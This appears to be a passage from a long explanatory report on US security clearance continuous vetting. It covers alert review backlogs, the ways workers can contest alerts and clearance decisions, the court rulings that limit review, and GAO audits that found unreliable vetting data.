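Even a small shortage of reviewers also creates a growing backlog. If 500,000 alerts arrive each quarter and the staff can review 450,000, 200,000 will be waiting after a year. A new alert at the back of that queue would wait about 40 days for review.

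### What reviewers drop when time is short

In six minutes, an analyst can compare a name and birth date, add up overdue debts and look for an earlier report of the same matter. Getting a court file or an explanation from the worker can take days or weeks. A second check adds little without these outside sources, as the earlier worked example showed, but hurried analysts are likely to skip them first because they take so long to get.

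In Thomas Walker's case, an analyst without the Ohio court file can either forward the alert, which would tell Walker's employer about another man's arrest, or close it on a guess. Closing it happens to be right for Walker, but it would be wrong for a worker who had committed the theft.

Good notes are also easy to skip. Writing only "closed, no action taken" about Karen Lewis's debts might save one analyst two minutes but add half an hour to the next analyst's work.

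Managers can also cut second reviews. If supervisors spent three minutes on each of 500,000 alerts, they would need 25,000 hours, the work of about 56 people. Dropping that review would immediately shorten the queue and improve the agency's quarterly figures, but the agency would not see the extra mistakes unless it measured them separately.

Adjudicators can also change the order in which they handle cases. In March, Donna McLeod of DCSA told NISPPAC that adjudicators were trying to quickly close new cases that had no unresolved issues. This helps many applicants and lowers the average waiting time. But a worker with a disputed alert has an unresolved issue, so they may wait longer while adjudicators finish the easy cases.

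### Ways to reduce the load

Agencies can raise the alert thresholds, let software close some alerts, give reviewers AI summaries or hire more staff. The table compares these options for 500,000 alerts that would otherwise take 30 minutes each to review. The savings are invented to illustrate why some options are more tempting than others.

| Response | Assumption | Analysts needed | Main error it risks |
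|---|---|---|---|
| Hire more staff | Every alert gets 30 minutes | 556 | Uneven decisions while new staff learn |
| Raise thresholds | 30 percent fewer alerts | 389 | Missing serious cases below the new line |
| AI summaries | Review takes 10 minutes | 185 | Repeating the summary's mistakes |
| Automatic closure | Software closes every low-risk alert | 44 | Closing a serious case that nobody has read |

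Automatic closure saves the most work, but it is the most dangerous option if an agency applies it to every alert rated low-risk. If one in 1,000 of those 460,000 alerts concerned a serious problem, the software would close 460 serious cases a quarter. Checking a random 2 percent by hand would take about ten analysts, who should find around nine of the 460. The agency could then estimate roughly how many serious cases the software misses, but most of them would remain undetected.

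Closing exact duplicates is much safer, as long as the first analyst left a clear note of the finding. This is another reason to protect the time analysts spend writing notes.

A higher threshold removes alerts before anyone can learn whether they mattered. In the earlier debt example, raising the limit to $40,000 would save 2,500 hours at 30 minutes an alert, equal to the work of between five and six analysts for a quarter, but the agency would miss 300 more cases. Few agencies would knowingly make that trade. A higher threshold makes more sense where an agency has found from its own results that a type of alert, such as one for minor traffic offenses, almost never leads to action.

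AI summaries keep a person in the process but risk leaving out facts, as described earlier. If 1 percent of summaries left out a decisive fact, that would affect 5,000 alerts a quarter. A reviewer who opened every original document to guard against this would lose most of the time saved. It would be better to use AI to request court files and find missing addresses, because that would give reviewers more independent evidence.

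Hiring more staff does the least damage to accuracy, but it is slow and expensive, and DCSA has to hire for every stage. If it hired only analysts, they would pass cases more quickly to investigators, who already have 27,000 waiting.

Coleman's proposal to involve facility security officers could save time at little public cost, since an officer often knows how to reach the employee and what documents to ask for. But if DCSA contacted the officer before validating an alert, employers would learn about arrests and debts wrongly attributed to their employees. Contacting the officer afterward would avoid most of that harm and still help DCSA reach the workers it has trouble finding.

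## How can a person contest an alert or the decision that follows?

A worker can contest a decision to deny or revoke a clearance through a written reply, a hearing and an appeal, but no comparable procedure exists for contesting an alert. Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, gives these rights to people when an agency finds that they don't meet the standards for access. An alert can delay a transfer or stay in a worker's file without any such finding, and the worker then has no decision to appeal. Few valid alerts in the Defense Department's Mirador pilot ended in a revocation, condition or warning, so most people with a valid alert probably never reach the formal procedure.

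### Answering the first inquiry

The first chance to object usually comes when a security officer asks about an alert or DCSA sends written questions, known as interrogatories. No one has yet proposed revoking the clearance, so a convincing answer can end the matter. Fingerprints or an address history can show that a record belongs to someone else. If the record is about the right person but contains a mistake, a certified court document or a letter from the lender will help more.

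DCSA's questions can come with serious warnings. ClearanceJobs quoted a letter that required a person to obtain their own treatment records because providers, who were also supposed to send them, often failed to do so. If the records did not arrive, DCSA would issue a "default decision" and the person could not reapply for a year. The article argues that DCSA has no authority to deny or discontinue a contractor's case on its own.

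This dispute matters because a default penalizes a person for not responding, without judging their conduct, so it may come without a statement of reasons and the hearing that goes with one. The "Loss of Jurisdiction" label that DCSA applies when a new questionnaire is late raises the same problem. A worker who needs more time should therefore ask for it in writing before the deadline.

### Correcting the source record

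Persuading one analyst does not correct the database, so the worker also has to go to whoever keeps the record.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act generally gives a credit bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute. The bureau must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify. The worker can also ask the bureau to notify anyone who received the report for employment purposes in the past two years. The worker would still be wise to send DCSA the corrected report directly, since DCSA's next annual credit check may be months away.

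Under the same law, an employer that plans to act against someone because of a credit report must normally give them a copy first. In a national security investigation, an agency head can delay this by finding in writing that sharing the report would endanger someone, expose classified information or otherwise seriously harm the investigation.

A person can get a copy of their FBI criminal history by submitting fingerprints. They can challenge an entry through the agency that supplied it or through the FBI, which forwards the challenge to that agency and changes the entry if the agency confirms the correction. If an arrest has no outcome listed, the person may have to persuade a court or prosecutor to send the outcome to the state repository. If the case was dismissed, a certified copy of the dismissal can settle the clearance question in the meantime.

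Sealing or expunging a record is of limited use because the clearance questionnaire requires applicants to list offenses even if a court has sealed or expunged them, with narrow exceptions for some drug convictions.

None of these procedures would do much for Thomas Walker, the engineer in the invented case. The Ohio court's record is accurate, but it describes another man, so the court has nothing to correct. The mistake was matching that record to Walker, and only the vetting agency or a company that supplied the match can fix it.

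### Getting access to vetting records

The Privacy Act of 1974 normally lets people see federal records about themselves and request corrections. ODNI has claimed exemptions for its continuous vetting records, which allow it to refuse when a worker asks to:

- learn whether the system holds a record about them
- see the record
- have the record amended
- find out who else has received it

ODNI has also exempted the system from the rule that agencies keep only relevant and necessary information about people.

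The exemptions are limited, and ODNI bases them on three provisions of the act. The first covers classified information, and the second investigative material compiled for law enforcement. The third covers material for deciding who may work for the government or see classified information, but only where releasing it would reveal a source the government promised to keep confidential. An ordinary court record or credit report has no such source, so the third exemption should rarely justify withholding one. ODNI can also keep any exemption already claimed by the agency that supplied a record. It still accepts requests for records that are not exempt.

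ODNI's notice covers only ODNI's own system. DCSA's records fall under a separate Defense Department notice, so a worker whose alert came from Mirador should apply to DCSA. Courts generally let people use the act's amendment procedure to correct facts, but not to overturn an agency's judgment.

These exemptions can also limit which documents a person can get in a formal case. Executive Order 12968 entitles a person facing denial or revocation to the documents behind the decision, but only to the extent that they could get them under the Privacy Act or the Freedom of Information Act. The agency may therefore be able to withhold the same records it could withhold in an ordinary request, even when the person's career is at stake.

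### Replying to a statement of reasons

The formal process begins with a statement of reasons, which lists the government's allegations under the relevant guidelines, such as a particular debt under Guideline F. Both executive orders require it to be as detailed as national security permits.

Contractor employees have 20 days to answer under oath, and they must admit or deny each allegation. A general denial is not enough. Anyone who wants a hearing must request it in the answer. Someone who does not reply can lose the clearance by default.

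According to *DOHA Hearings*, a guide on ClearedJobs.Net, the government's lawyer, called Department Counsel, has 20 days after receiving the worker's answer to demand a hearing, even if the worker did not ask for one. If neither side wants a hearing, the worker receives a file of the government's evidence and has 30 days to respond. That response is the last chance to add evidence. The worker must get at least 15 days' notice of any hearing.

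Whether a worker admits or denies an allegation affects who has to prove it. Under the contractor rules, the government must produce evidence for any fact the worker disputes, while the worker must prove mitigation and persuade the judge to grant the clearance. Walker should deny the arrest, because the government would then have to connect the Ohio record to him. Karen Lewis, whose debts came from her son's surgery, should admit them and send her repayment records.

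A credit bureau has 30 days to investigate a dispute, but a worker has only 20 days to answer a statement of reasons. A worker who waits for the statement before disputing a credit report may therefore have to answer without the result. Proof that the dispute is under way is weaker evidence than a corrected report, but it supports the worker's denial of the allegation.

### Contractors and government employees

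Administrative judges at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) hear clearance cases. Both contractor employees and the Defense Department's own personnel can appear before a judge, but the judge has more power in a contractor employee's case.

| | Contractor employees | Military and civilian employees |
|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Executive Order 10865 and Defense Directive 5220.6 | Executive Order 12968 and Defense Manual 5200.02 |
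| Timing of the DOHA hearing | Before the decision to deny or revoke | After DCSA denies or revokes eligibility, as part of an appeal |
| Judge's role | Decides the case | Recommends a result |
| Final review | DOHA's Appeal Board | The military department's or component's own appeals board |
| Written appeal without a hearing | Not the usual route | Available |

Contractors whom DCSA assesses for access to sensitive compartmented information, a restricted category of intelligence, follow the employee procedure. Other agencies run their own systems. The Department of Energy, for example, uses one set of rules to implement both executive orders.

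At a contractor's hearing, each side can call witnesses and question the other's. The judge decides whether a clearance is "clearly consistent with the national interest", the standard in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5220.6* (1992). Either side can appeal to a panel of three board members, who review the record and accept no new evidence. They look for errors such as ignoring important evidence or reaching a conclusion without explaining it. A worker who loses generally has to wait a year before reapplying.

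When a government employee appeals, a judge at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) can hear witnesses, find that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) made a mistake and recommend restoring the clearance, but the employee's own component makes the final decision. Executive Order 12968 offers some protection by requiring an appeals panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

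### The attempts to give everyone the same hearing

In a 2021 memo, the Department of Defense planned to remove this difference by having DOHA handle all hearings and appeals under the established procedures by September 30, 2022. The plan was never fully carried out, but in December 2022 a senior official ordered the department to offer the contractor procedure to military and civilian personnel who had lost eligibility since the end of that September.

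In April 2023, the department adopted a different reform, which added a personal appearance before DCSA made its decision. DCSA offered this appearance in cases with a statement of reasons dated December 9, 2024 or later. ClearanceJobs' *DoD Clarifies Changes to Security Clearance Due Process Procedures for Certain Groups* (2025) called the change "promising" because employees could previously reply only in writing before DCSA decided. Employees kept their right to a DOHA hearing after the decision.

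The new appearance was much more limited than a DOHA hearing. According to DCSA's *Security Review Proceedings FAQ* (2026), it took place by video before a senior adjudicator at the agency, and nobody could record it. The worker could bring a lawyer or one other person, who could give advice and make brief comments at the end. The worker could not call or question witnesses. DCSA staff wrote a summary for the official file.

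The Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, ended the program on February 6, 2026, the day that FAQ was last updated. Executive Order 12968 requires a personal appearance before an authority "other than the investigating entity". In the Department of War's *Legal Determination* (2026), Matthews concluded that DCSA could not hold these appearances because it conducts the government's background investigations. He also found that DCSA had failed to respect the right to counsel, allow witness testimony or provide the government's evidence in time.

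Matthews declared every decision based on one of these appearances void and ordered DCSA to send the cases to DOHA. If a worker lost, DOHA must check whether DCSA denied them due process and, if so, find a remedy. DOHA must also review cases that workers won, looking for errors that may have harmed national security, and it can order a new hearing. Neither Matthews nor DCSA has published the number of people affected.

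The Justice Department supported his reading in a legal opinion of May 11. According to ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon Legal Opinion Ends DCSA Security Clearance Hearing Program* (2026), the opinion extends the ban to defense intelligence agencies that conduct additional investigations of their own staff. One reason to separate the two roles is that an outside reviewer can take "a fresh view of the evidence".

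Everyone covered by the main Defense Department procedures can now seek a hearing at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA), but the hearings differ. In DOHA's *Personal Appearance Program*, judges still send a recommendation to employees' component boards. Matthews did not explain whether DOHA will also offer the earlier appearance, before DCSA makes its decision.

Federal News Network (2026) reported that in January the Air Force ended in-person and virtual hearings for people who lose access to its special access programs, which protect especially sensitive projects. They now appeal in writing, and the office that oversees the programs makes the final decision.

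### A case about missing medical records

A hearing decision does not have to record how the government first learned of an arrest or debt, so cases that began with an alert are hard to identify. But one published appeal, involving an Air Force civilian who received the contractor procedure because of the December 2022 order, shows how a poorly documented fact can decide a case.

The statement of reasons listed alcohol-related incidents, including drunk-driving arrests in 1994, 1996, 2014 and 2019. At the hearing, Department Counsel asked the man what a treatment center had advised in 2020. He answered that it was "pretty much to abstain," but said he would have to check the paperwork to be sure. No medical record in evidence confirmed the advice. He had taken two drinks in 2022, and he testified that his current counselor had not told him to stop drinking altogether.

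The judge denied the clearance after finding that the man had ignored medical advice. In the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Appeal Board Decision* (2023), two of the three board members sent the case to a different judge for a new hearing because the first judge had not explained how he resolved the conflicting evidence about the advice and had relied heavily on an accusation missing from the statement of reasons. The man therefore had no fair notice that he needed to answer that accusation.

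The third member, Allison Marie, would have upheld the denial. She argued that a statement of reasons need not be as strict as a criminal indictment, as long as the person has reasonable notice and a real chance to respond.

The majority's rule helps workers whose alerts lead officials to investigate other parts of their lives. If the statement of reasons alleges only unpaid debts, a judge cannot revoke the clearance over a drinking problem that comes up at the hearing unless the government first amends the statement. But the protection is slow. The man received his statement of reasons in February 2022 and almost 16 months later had won only another hearing.

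### How often do people win?

No official figure shows how often people overturn decisions that began with a continuous vetting alert. DCSA and DOHA also give no general success rate in their descriptions of the process.

A success rate would also depend on which cases are counted. Suppose 100 people receive a statement of reasons. Thirty convince the adjudicator with a written reply, 30 leave their jobs or never answer, and 40 go to a hearing, where 12 win. The success rate is 30 percent at the hearing, 60 percent among everyone who contested the case, and 42 percent among everyone who received a statement. None of these figures would measure how many of the original alerts were wrong, because people with strong evidence are more likely to settle their cases early and people with good job offers may leave.

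### Losing access before a hearing

In his 2026 memo, Matthews did not change the power to suspend access before a hearing. He noted that the head of a defense component can use it "at any time". The 2021 plan also preserved this power.

An agency can suspend a clearance before a hearing because it cannot wait months for a judge if an alert suggests that someone is about to harm a colleague or leave the country with secrets. But a suspended contractor employee can lose pay while waiting. Defense regulations provide faster procedures for contractors whose clearances the government has suspended, according to *DOHA Hearings*. A worker who wins eventually regains eligibility, but the decision does not by itself restore the lost job or pay.

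### Evidence the worker cannot see

Most alerts rest on unclassified court and credit records, which a worker can usually get from the source. A worker may not be able to see the evidence from a terrorism check, because the government may classify it. Federal law also generally forbids banks and officials from telling someone that a bank has reported their transactions as suspicious, so a worker may have to explain a payment without knowing who questioned it or why.

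Executive Order 10865 allows the government to use some classified evidence against contractor employees without showing it to them. They must receive a summary that is as detailed as national security permits, and the judge must take into account that they could not examine the original. If they lose, the head of the department must personally review the case. Under Executive Order 12968, an agency head or principal deputy can withhold any part of the procedure by certifying that providing it would reveal classified information and thereby damage national security.

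A similar conflict arises over secret surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act requires the government to notify people before using evidence from such surveillance against them in a proceeding. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Security Clearance Adjudications by the DOJ Access Review Committee* (2011) concluded that this duty generally applies to the Justice Department's own clearance appeals. It also warned that notice could raise constitutional problems in a particular case if it exposed information protected by executive privilege. A summary can help a worker who recognizes the event it describes, but is much less useful to someone like Walker, who needs the details to show that the event involved another person.

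### What courts will review

The contractor hearing exists because of a Supreme Court case. William Greene was an engineer and executive at a Navy contractor. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance, partly because of statements from informants whom he could not identify or question, and he lost his job. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the court ruled that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorized the Defense Department to take away someone's livelihood this way. It did not decide whether the Constitution prohibited the practice. President Dwight Eisenhower responded the next year with Executive Order 10865, which authorized a clearance procedure and gave contractor employees a hearing.

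Three decades later, the court sharply limited judges' power to review the decision itself. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record and past drinking. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of civil servants. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board could not examine whether the Navy was right to deny him a clearance.

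The court reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that granting one requires predicting future behavior. It said officials with the necessary expertise should make that prediction, and that outsiders are poorly placed to decide how much risk is acceptable. The court also saw a conflict in standards, because the board normally asks whether the evidence makes an agency's case more likely than not, while clearance rules resolve doubts in favor of security. The board can still check whether the job required a clearance, whether the agency denied one and whether it gave proper notice of the dismissal.

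The court left Congress free to provide more review, and Congress has done so for whistleblowers. A federal law prohibits agencies from using clearance decisions to punish protected disclosures and lets employees bring retaliation claims through an administrative appeal. Because the employee must show retaliation, the appeal does not help someone whose only complaint is a mistaken record.

*Egan* also affects people who never see classified information. In *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013), a federal appeals court applied it to an accounting technician and a commissary worker who held "sensitive" positions, so the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Defense Department's reasons for finding them ineligible.

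Constitutional claims have a stronger basis. *Webster v. Doe* (1988) concerned an employee whom the CIA dismissed after he disclosed that he was gay. The Supreme Court held that the law gave the agency's director wide discretion over dismissals but did not clearly stop courts from hearing claims that a dismissal violated the Constitution. Doe challenged his dismissal rather than a clearance decision, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether the reasoning also covers clearances. In July 2026, the Fourth Circuit ruled that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence must let officers dismissed over diversity-related assignments appeal, as Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal* reported. The government has asked the full court to reconsider.

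### False reports and adjudicators' judgments

*Rattigan v. Holder* (2012) is the case most relevant to an alert. Wilfred Rattigan, a Black FBI official who had converted to Islam, had complained of discrimination. He claimed that colleagues retaliated by reporting unfounded security concerns about him. The FBI investigated and let him keep his clearance, but he sued over the report.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, distinguished between reporting a concern and judging it. A court cannot review the adjudicator's prediction, but it can hear a discrimination or retaliation claim that an employee reported information for an unlawful reason, knowing it was false. The court required actual knowledge because the government depends on employees to report even uncertain doubts, and a lower standard might discourage honest reports. Rattigan, who brought the case, could not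 meet this test and lost in 2015.

Software makes the test harder to meet. If a program adds a stranger's arrest to Walker's file, nobody has lied, and the program has no motive. An analyst who passes on the record without checking it may be careless, but carelessness is not enough under *Rattigan*. The ruling could still help if a supervisor deliberately entered a false report into the vetting system and that report led to an investigation.

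The same court took a narrower view of its powers in *Lee v. Garland* (2024). The FBI had revoked an agent's clearance after he failed polygraph tests, and he brought discrimination and constitutional claims. The D.C. Circuit rejected them because it treated the merits of a clearance decision as a political question, which the Constitution leaves to another branch of government. A worker who claims that an adjudicator gave too much weight to a debt because of bias would face the same obstacle, at least in that court.

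General policies may be easier to challenge than individual decisions. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit considered whether questions on a Defense Department security form violated the Constitution. By the same logic, a court might consider a claim that an alert threshold unlawfully targets people of one religion, even if it would not decide whether a particular worker should keep a clearance. Such a case would be difficult to bring while most thresholds are secret.

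### *Zaid* and the rulings of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of a list of people, including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers and other national security employees. Zaid sued, and on December 23 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) blocked the government from enforcing the order against him. The court found, as courts had in four earlier rulings in favor of law firms, that the government could not use "summary revocation" to punish lawyers for representing its opponents.

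The ruling does not change the ordinary process. The government told the court in January that it would restore Zaid's clearance during the appeal but left open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for new reasons, according to Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al*.

In the latest reported step in the case, the D.C. Circuit heard it alongside the law firms' cases on May 14, 2026. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reported that the government's lawyer argued courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, even if it was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe. In Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026), the law professor Stephen Gillers judged the law firms' arguments more persuasive. But a hearing doesn't reliably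 predict the ruling, and the government can cite *Lee*, a recent precedent from the same court.

Another appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, relied on *Egan* in April 2026 to reject a former Homeland Security employee's claim that the department had held up his clearance in retaliation for a disability complaint. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker’s Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) reported that the judges described *Egan* as a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning that a court has the power to hear such a case even though *Egan* may require it to reject the claim. The difference rarely helps a worker, but the government could lose *Egan*'s protection if it fails to raise the argument in time.

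If Zaid wins on appeal, people who lose their clearances as open punishment, without an individual assessment, will have a clearer route to court. The ruling will do much less for workers who went through the normal process and disagree with the result.

### Should courts do more?

The government's first argument is constitutional. In its appeal against Zaid, the Justice Department argued that the executive branch controls access to sensitive national security material and that judges should not second-guess its decisions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026). There are also practical arguments. A judge who wrongly restores a clearance could cause a leak that can't be undone. A lawsuit may force the government to choose between revealing a source and losing the case. Officials who fear being sued may ignore warnings.

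Critics answer that unlimited discretion lets officials disguise punishment as a security judgment. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (Follansbee, Spitzer and Michelman, 2026) supported Zaid on behalf of five civil liberties groups. The government's position at the May hearing illustrates the critics' concern, because it would leave even an admitted abuse without a remedy in court. Internal appeals are an imperfect substitute for court review, because DCSA held its own hearings for more than a year before the Pentagon's lawyer found them unlawful.

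The argument from expertise is strongest when the facts are clear and the dispute is about the future, such as whether Lewis will keep paying her debts. It is much weaker when the question is whether Walker is the man police arrested in Ohio. Judges routinely decide questions of identity, usually from unclassified evidence, and need no special knowledge of espionage.

The two kinds of question are harder to separate in practice. If an adjudicator revoked Walker's clearance because the unresolved Ohio record left a doubt, a court that overruled the decision would be deciding how much doubt is acceptable for national security, which *Egan* forbids. Unless Congress changes the law, Walker therefore has his best chance of proving that the arrest is not his at the DOHA hearing, where the government has to produce its evidence and he can challenge it.

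## What have auditors found?

Government auditors have looked much more closely at how agencies count and time their vetting work than at whether alerts are right. GAO warned in 2017 that ODNI had no plan for measuring how well the automated checks worked. In 2025, GAO found that most of the clearance data it tested were wrong or missing, including nearly every figure on how agencies handle alerts. Inspectors general, who audit departments from within, have found similar errors in timing data, and have also found cases where people kept their access despite a warning.

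### The 2017 audit and the missing measures

In November 2017, GAO reported on whether ODNI was ready to run the program, then called continuous evaluation, across the government. In October 2016, ODNI had told agencies to run certain checks on part of their cleared workforce as a first step. Agencies were supposed to complete the first phase by the end of September 2017. But GAO found that ODNI had not settled key aspects of the program and had no plans for implementing it, monitoring it or measuring its performance. All seven agencies that GAO interviewed said the lack of guidance had made it harder to plan and to estimate costs, according to Government Executive's *Delayed Security Clearance Reforms Could Increase Costs for Agencies* (2017).

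GAO recommended that ODNI develop performance measures for the program and a plan to deal with its effect on agencies' resources. ODNI agreed, but when GAO followed up in December 2021, officials said they would not act until the program was fully in place. GAO then suggested that Congress consider requiring the measures by law.

Early results can mislead, which is a reason to wait before evaluating the automated checks. The Army's pilot, for example, turned up years of accumulated records in a single search. But waiting also meant losing a comparison group. In March 2021, about a quarter of the eligible national security population was still not enrolled in the checks. ODNI could have compared the problems found in that group with those found in the enrolled group, allowing for differences between the two. That comparison is no longer possible because the national security workforce is now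 enrolled and periodic reinvestigation has ended.

The government was also slow to measure the quality of the decisions. GAO's *Government-wide Personnel Security Clearance Process*, a web page archived in December 2020, notes that the executive branch had taken no steps to develop performance measures for adjudications. New vetting measures took effect in October 2025. GAO has examined two that cover alerts, but both measure time, so they can't be used to answer the question GAO raised in 2017.

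### The December 2025 audit

The House Armed Services Committee wanted to know whether ODNI's clearance data were reliable and whether ODNI used them well. Agencies must send ODNI 363 statistics every quarter. GAO chose 45 of them and requested the underlying case records for April through June 2024 from seven agencies, including DCSA, which reports for most of the Defense Department, and the much smaller National Capital Planning Commission. Some records were unavailable, and GAO added a few statistics for DCSA, so GAO had 305 to test across the seven agencies.

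Auditors checked most statistics by recalculating them from the agency's case records and comparing the results with the original figures. They checked the number of people with clearances by comparing two boxes on the same form that should have held the same number. They counted a statistic as incomplete if the agency had not supplied it.

GAO found that 118 of the 305 statistics were inaccurate and 73 were missing, a combined 63 percent.

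| What the statistics measure | Tested | Inaccurate | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to complete clearances | 42 | 36 | 0 |
| Number of people with clearances | 28 | 14 | 10 |
| Investigations started | 48 | 23 | 14 |
| Adjudications waiting | 56 | 20 | 12 |
| Adjudications completed | 112 | 23 | 24 |
| Acceptance of other agencies' decisions | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Average time to adjudicate an alert | 6 | 2 | 4 |
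| Average time to remove access after an alert | 7 | 0 | 6 |

Two problems make the overall result look somewhat worse than it was. The planning commission supplied none of its 39 statistics, which were more than half of all those missing, and a single mistake by DCSA made another 30 inaccurate. Of the remaining statistics, 52 percent were still inaccurate or missing.

Of the 118 inaccurate statistics, 60 were off by at least 50 percent, though GAO also counted statistics that were off by 1 percent. GAO measured each error by dividing the difference between two figures by their average. For example, the Treasury Department reported starting 51 top secret investigations of government employees, but its records showed six. The difference is 45 and the average is 28.5, so the error is about 158 percent.

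The real error rate could be higher than 63 percent, because GAO could not check whether the case records matched what had happened. If an agency carried out 25 investigations but recorded only 10 and reported 10 to ODNI, GAO would have found no error. GAO also chose its agencies and statistics by judgment, so the percentages do not apply to the government as a whole, although the seven agencies report on more than 90 percent of people with clearances.

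### An averaging error that hid delays

DCSA's mistake affected the figures ODNI pays most attention to. The government judged agencies on their fastest 90 percent of cases. In its guidance, ODNI instructed agencies to drop the slowest tenth of cases by total time and use the rest for every average. DCSA did that for the overall average, but for each phase it went back to the full set and dropped the slowest tenth in that phase.

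Suppose an agency completes ten cases. Nine take 10 days to adjudicate and one takes 100, but one of the nine has such a long investigation that it is the slowest case overall. Under ODNI's method, the agency drops that case and keeps the 100-day adjudication, so the average adjudication time is 20 days. Under DCSA's method, the agency drops the 100-day adjudication instead, so the average is 10 days.

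The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported that the General Services Administration took an average of 8 days to adjudicate a case, while the Government Accountability Office calculated 14. The error also led ODNI to conclude that the Defense Department had met a goal for contractor clearances that it had actually missed.

DCSA used this method from fiscal 2020 until it corrected the calculation for fiscal 2025. The method affected 95 percent of clearances completed across the government, and the Performance Accountability Council published the resulting figures in its quarterly reports. The official times for the phases of a clearance during those years are therefore probably shorter than the actual times.

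### What was wrong with the alert data

GAO tested two measures of continuous vetting: the average time an agency takes to adjudicate an alert that needed investigation, and the average time it takes to remove someone's access after a validated alert indicates an imminent threat. Only one of the 13 figures tested passed, a failure rate of 92 percent. The audit's summary chart gives 86 percent for continuous vetting, but GAO's more detailed data show that this is the rate for the access-removal measure alone.

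Of the 12 flawed figures, ten were missing and two were inaccurate. The US Agency for International Development's reported average time to adjudicate an alert was off by nearly 10 percent, and another agency's was off by at least 100 percent. The General Services Administration could not produce the case records behind its average, so GAO left that figure out of the test.

DCSA did not report how long it took to remove access because, according to its officials, its IT systems did not record the information. This is a serious gap because DCSA presents quick removal as a main benefit of continuous vetting.

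The audit also defines the first measure inconsistently. In one table it is the time to "validate" an alert, but everywhere else it is the time to adjudicate one. Validation may take minutes and adjudication months, so an agency that confused the two would report a meaningless average.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images and maps, included decisions on continuous vetting alerts in its count of completed adjudications, although ODNI's instructions limited the count to initial investigations and reinvestigations. The agency reported 839 completed adjudications for contractors with top secret clearances, but GAO found 142. GAO does not say how much of the difference came from alerts.

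Agencies must also tell ODNI how many alerts they receive, but that number was not among the statistics GAO tested. The audit therefore does not show whether the council's quarterly chart of DCSA's alerts is accurate.

### ODNI's use of the data and its objections

GAO also compared ODNI's oversight with 13 recommended practices for managing by evidence. ODNI generally followed the practice on leadership commitment, partly followed 11 others and did not follow the one on generating new evidence. Its stated goal of a "trusted workforce" was too broad to test against results.

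ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data to assess progress only toward timeliness goals. They expected the new performance measures to help them assess progress better. Until then, an agency whose analysts closed every alert after a glance could look successful, because its times would be excellent and ODNI's review of the numbers would not reveal the serious cases the analysts had missed. ODNI's assessment teams might notice the problem because they read agencies' case files, but GAO does not report what those teams have found about alerts.

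ODNI had also done little to find errors in the data. Its staff looked for anomalies and asked agencies about discrepancies, but officials at most of the seven agencies said they had received no feedback. Since 2018 each agency has had to name a senior official responsible for its data. Most of the agencies could not identify theirs, and ODNI did not know who these officials were.

GAO made four recommendations:

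- ODNI should create a process for assessing the data it receives.
- It should issue guidance on how agencies should check their own data.
- It should define the senior data official's duties and make sure every agency has one.
- It should build GAO's evidence practices into vetting policy and oversight.

ODNI neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations. It argued that GAO's data standards were written for auditors and that ODNI had neither the expertise nor the infrastructure to conduct audits. GAO replied that any organization can adapt the standards, and it changed the recommendation to allow standards from other bodies. ODNI also said that it relies on cooperation because it has no traditional enforcement powers, and that making sure agencies followed the guidance would take a lot of work. In response, GAO asked ODNI to "monitor" agencies' compliance instead of ensuring it. On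 the other two recommendations, ODNI said it could send guidance to the officials already in charge of Trusted Workforce 2.0 at each agency, and that the reform already had a periodic review.

Many of the errors would have been easy to find. Five of the seven agencies gave two different answers to the same question on the same form, and a simple automatic comparison would have caught every such contradiction. The objection about resources is still partly valid, since more than 100 agencies send in data.

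ODNI still had not addressed the reliability of its clearance data in July 2026, the head of GAO wrote in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the acting intelligence director, William Pulte. ODNI had 44 open recommendations in June, and GAO considered six of them priorities, including one for a procedure to assess agencies' data. ODNI had carried out 48 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent for agencies overall.

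### What agencies and contractors told GAO

A GAO survey published in May 2025 is more favorable to continuous vetting. Congress had told GAO to ask agencies and contractors how the vetting reforms were working. All 45 agencies GAO approached had replied by September 2024. GAO asked the 40 that were adjudicating alerts how the reforms had affected that work.

| Effect on adjudicating alerts | Improved | No change | Reduced | No basis to judge |
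|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 27 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Quality of information | 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Timeliness | 29 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Ability to mitigate risk | 29 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Agencies criticized some parts of the reforms. Only 10 of 30 said the quality of information had improved for adjudicating new employees' investigations, compared with 30 of 40 for alerts. Of the 43 agencies that had to adapt their IT systems, 42 found it at least somewhat challenging. Because agencies were willing to criticize these parts, their preference for continuous vetting deserves some weight.

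Officials can usually tell whether they now hear about arrests and debts sooner, but they are poorly placed to judge accuracy, because wrongly closed alerts and missed problems rarely come to light. Respondents may also have had a stake in the program's success. The survey gives the tiny Railroad Retirement Board the same weight as the Defense Department, so "30 of 40 agencies" does not mean three quarters of alerts.

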